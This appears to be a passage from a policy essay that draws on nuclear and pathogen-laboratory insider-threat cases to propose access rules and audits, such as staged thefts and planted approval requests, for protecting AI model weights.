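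A 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland is the most troubling case for two-person control. Northern Bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves took both managers' families hostage, and the managers helped them remove £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. A second approver gives no protection if a criminal can threaten both people at home. Choosing approvers at random, which already hinders collusion, would also make this kind of coercion harder. A developer could also give each approver a duress code that appears to approve the request but stops the transfer and alerts security.

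Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him. The people who run a developer's monitoring software could do the same unless someone else handles alerts about them. Bunn and Sagan want the strictest reviews for staff who know the most about how the organization protects itself.

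Their advice on unhappy employees would cost the least to follow. They cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 percent of the attacks came after a bad event at work, such as a demotion, a dispute or a dismissal. They suggest complaint procedures that lead to visible results, recognition for good work, and action against bullying managers. A bad event at work, like other warning signs, isn't enough to identify a saboteur, but the finding is a good reason for a developer to remove someone's access to the weights before telling them they've lost their job.

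Bunn and Sagan looked for failures, so a regulator can use their collection to learn how controls fail, but not how often the same controls work.

### When more guards reduce security

Sagan argued in a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards at a nuclear site, the natural response to a security failure, can make the site less secure. An added guard may be an insider threat. Guards may also become less careful because each expects another to respond, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

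Guards can themselves be insider threats. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her, and one had recently joined a team that had grown because of outside threats.

A calculation shows how the balance can change. Suppose outsiders have a 5 percent chance of attacking a site in a given year, each guard independently has an 80 percent chance of stopping them, and each guard has a 0.5 percent chance of stealing the material.

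| Guards | Loss to outsiders | Loss to a guard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The second guard reduces the total risk, but the third brings it back to where it started. Even this example overstates the benefit of extra guards, because it assumes that they don't rely on each other. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons site in Tennessee and hammered on a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The armed guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months.

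Sagan's argument applies to people who can do harm alone. A second approver doesn't add to the risk in the same way if the system requires both approvals, because neither person can release anything without the other. But a developer that responds to every incident by hiring security engineers with broad access to its systems may well be adding people who could do harm alone. Before hiring another, it should ask whether that person could copy the weights and whether the job requires that ability.

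### Why few known incidents prove little

A developer's claim that it has never lost a model is weak evidence that the rules work. A regulator might be tempted to accept it, but the same reasoning led the Pentagon to stop testing for LSD.

Suppose ten developers follow an access rule for five years, or 50 company-years in total, and none reports a theft. If each developer had a 6 percent chance of a theft every year, the chance of no thefts would be 0.94^50, or about 5 percent. By the usual 5 percent threshold, the record barely rules out a yearly risk of 6 percent, or an average of three thefts over the period. If developers notice only one theft in three, it barely rules out a yearly risk of 18 percent, or an average of nine thefts.

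The nuclear evidence suggests that organizations miss thefts. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, which lists cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium, gives "police investigation" as the way Smirnov's uranium came to light, but that investigation was about batteries. Zaitseva and Steinhausler say that each amount he took was below the detection limits and that police arrested him "by pure chance." Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders probably also committed the thefts whose circumstances remain unknown, because nobody noticed that the material was missing.

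Smirnov had to carry his uranium to a buyer, which gave the police a chance to find it that they don't get when a thief sends weights over the internet.

Even if no thefts had occurred, that wouldn't show that the rules prevented them, since perhaps nobody tried. A researcher would need to compare similar sites with different rules, or the same sites before and after a change. Bunn and Sagan mention an NRC study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites from 1974 to 1980, mostly by insiders. The public record since the NRC's 1991 access rule contains fewer such acts. One suspected case is from 2012, when someone apparently put coolant in the oil system of a backup generator at the San Onofre plant in California. The rule may have helped, but the United States was also building many more reactors in the 1970s, with large temporary workforces, and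 the NRC has kept more security information secret since 2001.

The access rules may still work, for example by deterring people who then never apply for a job at a plant and so don't appear in any statistics. Given this uncertainty, a regulator should start collecting evidence before it imposes the rules on AI developers, because afterward there will be no developers who aren't subject to them for comparison.

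### Pathogen laboratories after the anthrax letters

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens are a closer precedent for AI research than power plants. Their scientists need to handle the pathogens to do their work, many come from abroad, and a thief can grow more from a tiny sample while the original stays in the freezer. Weights are even easier to copy, since growing and spreading a pathogen takes skill.

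In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from.

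If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the attacker was a trusted expert with a long career and good reasons to have the material. A panel of behavioral experts later reviewed his psychiatric records and concluded that his history should have kept him from getting access. After the letters, the Army set up a reliability program for its pathogen laboratories, and Ivins kept working with dangerous agents under it for several years.

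Congress had already tightened the law with acts passed in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories that hold "select agents," the pathogens and toxins the government lists as most dangerous, must register, and the FBI must check everyone who has access. The FBI looks for specific disqualifications, such as a felony conviction or illegal drug use, but the check doesn't include a psychological assessment or continued observation. After the FBI named Ivins, officials considered whether to add both and require a national personnel reliability program like the ones for nuclear weapons.

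The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability program in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The board found too little evidence that such programs identify dangerous insiders to justify the burden. It worried that intrusive checks would drive scientists out of research needed for vaccines and treatments. It preferred to strengthen laboratories' existing hiring and supervision practices and to encourage scientists to take responsibility for raising concerns about colleagues.

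This is a serious objection to copying the nuclear rules for AI, because the board considered nearly the same measures for a similar workforce. But the board found a lack of evidence, which doesn't show that the measures fail. It also had to consider every agent on a list of about 80, many of which would be poor weapons. A rule that covers 340 people at a developer is closer to a rule for the few worst pathogens.

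The government later adopted roughly that compromise. An executive order in July 2010 told agencies to identify the agents that posed the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and a rule in October 2012 created a "Tier 1" list of about a dozen, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Laboratories that hold them must assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access and continue to assess them afterward. Staff must have a way to report concerns about themselves and their peers. The laboratory must also limit who may enter outside normal working hours. (The FBI had made much of the nights that Ivins spent alone in his laboratory shortly before the mailings.)

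The Tier 1 rule leaves far more to the institution than section 73.56 does, because each laboratory designs its own assessment. A university can use procedures it already has, but two laboratories could judge the same scientist differently. The rule also doesn't generally require two people to be present. A two-person requirement would be easier to justify for AI, since software can enforce much of it.

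The best-known study of whether the controls hampered research covers the laws of 2001 and 2002, which predate Tier 1. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after those laws, and used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that isn't a select agent, for comparison. The number of papers and researchers grew after 2002, and more institutions worked together, though the team had expected a decline. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for some anthrax research.

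The study found two kinds of damage. Authors left the field and were replaced faster than in the comparison group, and the cost per paper rose by a factor of about two to five.

The security rules probably don't explain all of that increase. Government funding for biodefense rose enormously after 2001, some of it paid for new buildings, and new research groups take years to publish. The study also can't separate the cost of checking people from the cost of locks, inventories and inspections. Still, a field can become much less efficient while it grows, so a regulator that only counted AI papers or models could easily miss the harm.

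Counting papers also misses work that people abandon. Casadevall and Imperiale (2010) gathered reports of laboratories that had destroyed collections of microbes rather than comply with the select agent rules. An AI rule might similarly lead a developer to delete a five-year-old checkpoint to avoid guarding it, and a safety researcher who later wanted to know when some behavior first appeared would not be able to examine it.

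To measure how much the rules hinder AI research, a regulator could phase them in and compare teams that have moved into a weight enclave with similar teams that haven't. It should record how long experiments take, how many people ask to transfer to other work, and how many proposed experiments are never run. Personnel checks and technical controls should start on different dates, so that researchers can tell which causes the delay.

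### Tests for an AI developer

Staged thefts are a reasonable way to test a developer's controls, since an auditor can't wait for real ones. However, Baweja and colleagues warn that results on substitute measures may not carry over to real insiders.

#### Staged thefts

The auditor first places a decoy file in protected storage. It has the same size and format as a real model but contains random numbers. A volunteer with an ordinary researcher's permissions then tries to get it out, and only a handful of people at the company know about the test. The auditor records how much data leaves before anyone notices, how long staff take to stop the transfer, and whether they identify the volunteer.

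Because a researcher is only one kind of insider, the auditor should repeat the test with a storage administrator, with two employees working together, and with an AI agent running under an engineer's name. An executive could also ask an administrator for a copy to see whether the administrator provides it. At least one attempt should be slow, like Smirnov's, removing a little each day for three months.

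Nuclear exercises offer some guidance on how often to test the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes that companies holding the most sensitive material run at least two tactical drills a year for each shift, one of them against a mock adversary. Testing every shift makes sense for a developer too, because two tired administrators at 4 a.m. may respond very differently from a full team at noon.

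A perfect result deserves some suspicion. If a developer stops all 20 staged thefts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, since at that rate it would stop all 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20). The volunteers may also have missed methods that a real thief would use. Bunn and Sagan quote a maxim from the vulnerability assessment team at Argonne National Laboratory that any assessment that finds few or no vulnerabilities is "worthless and wrong." The regulator should therefore choose the auditor, and the auditor's next contract shouldn't depend on whether the developer liked the last report.

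#### Planted approval requests

Nuclear operators already check the laboratories that test their workers' urine by sending them disguised samples with known contents. An auditor could check approvers in the same way, by sending them fake requests to release weights. The system would let the approver decide, then block the transfer even if the approver had allowed it.

If each of the hypothetical developer's 40 administrators gets one bad request a month, the auditor has 480 results after a year. If the administrators approve 48 of these, the measured error rate is 10 percent, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether training or a lighter workload makes a difference. A quarter's results would be much less precise, so a developer shouldn't conclude much from one good month.

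The bad requests an auditor uses to test approvers should vary. Some could carry a senior manager's name and a tight deadline, while others could hide an unfamiliar destination among familiar ones. The auditor also needs to count how often approvers refuse legitimate requests, because someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the bad ones.

Malmstrom shows the danger of using individual scores in promotion decisions. If managers do the same here, approvers will start warning each other about the month's planted requests. The regulator should receive the rate for the whole group, and individual results should go only to whoever runs the training.

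#### Stale permissions

A permission is stale if its holder no longer needs it. The auditor can check whether each person on the access list still needs access, then calculate the share who don't. If 34 of the 340 people who can read the weights have moved to other work, 10 percent of the permissions are stale.

Deciding who needs access is difficult. Software can list people who haven't used a permission for 31 days, but an administrator who handles emergencies may go months without using theirs, and a thief would use a stale permission regularly, which would keep it off the list. The auditor should therefore pick a sample of names and ask the leader of each project, not the manager who renewed the permission, what the person does there.

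Personnel records offer a quick way to check whether managers are reviewing access renewals. If 60 of the 340 people changed teams during the year and managers approved every renewal, either all 60 still needed the same access in their new jobs or the managers weren't reading the list.

The auditor should also search for copies of the weights that nobody recorded. In 2009 the institute at Fort Detrick stopped most of its research to count what was in its freezers, and found more than 9,000 vials that weren't in its database. A developer that has saved hundreds of checkpoints from each training run could easily have unrecorded copies too, and an access list for the official copy doesn't protect them.

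#### Time taken to remove access

Revocation time should run from the company's decision that someone must lose access until that person's last way in stops working. Disabling the main account often leaves other ways in, such as a working badge, an open session, a login at the cloud provider, a share of a decryption key or an AI agent running overnight. The auditor can check by trying each of them with the help of an employee who has just changed jobs.

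The auditor should report the longest time that any departing employee kept access and explain the delay, because an average can hide the cases that matter. If 49 of 50 departing employees lose access within an hour and the last one keeps it for six days, the average is under four hours, even though one person had most of a week to copy the model.

How quickly a developer needs to remove someone's access depends on its other controls. Without a strict limit on outgoing data, even an hour could be long enough to copy a whole model. An auditor who finds that removal is slow should test that limit next, on a day when the developer is about to release a model.
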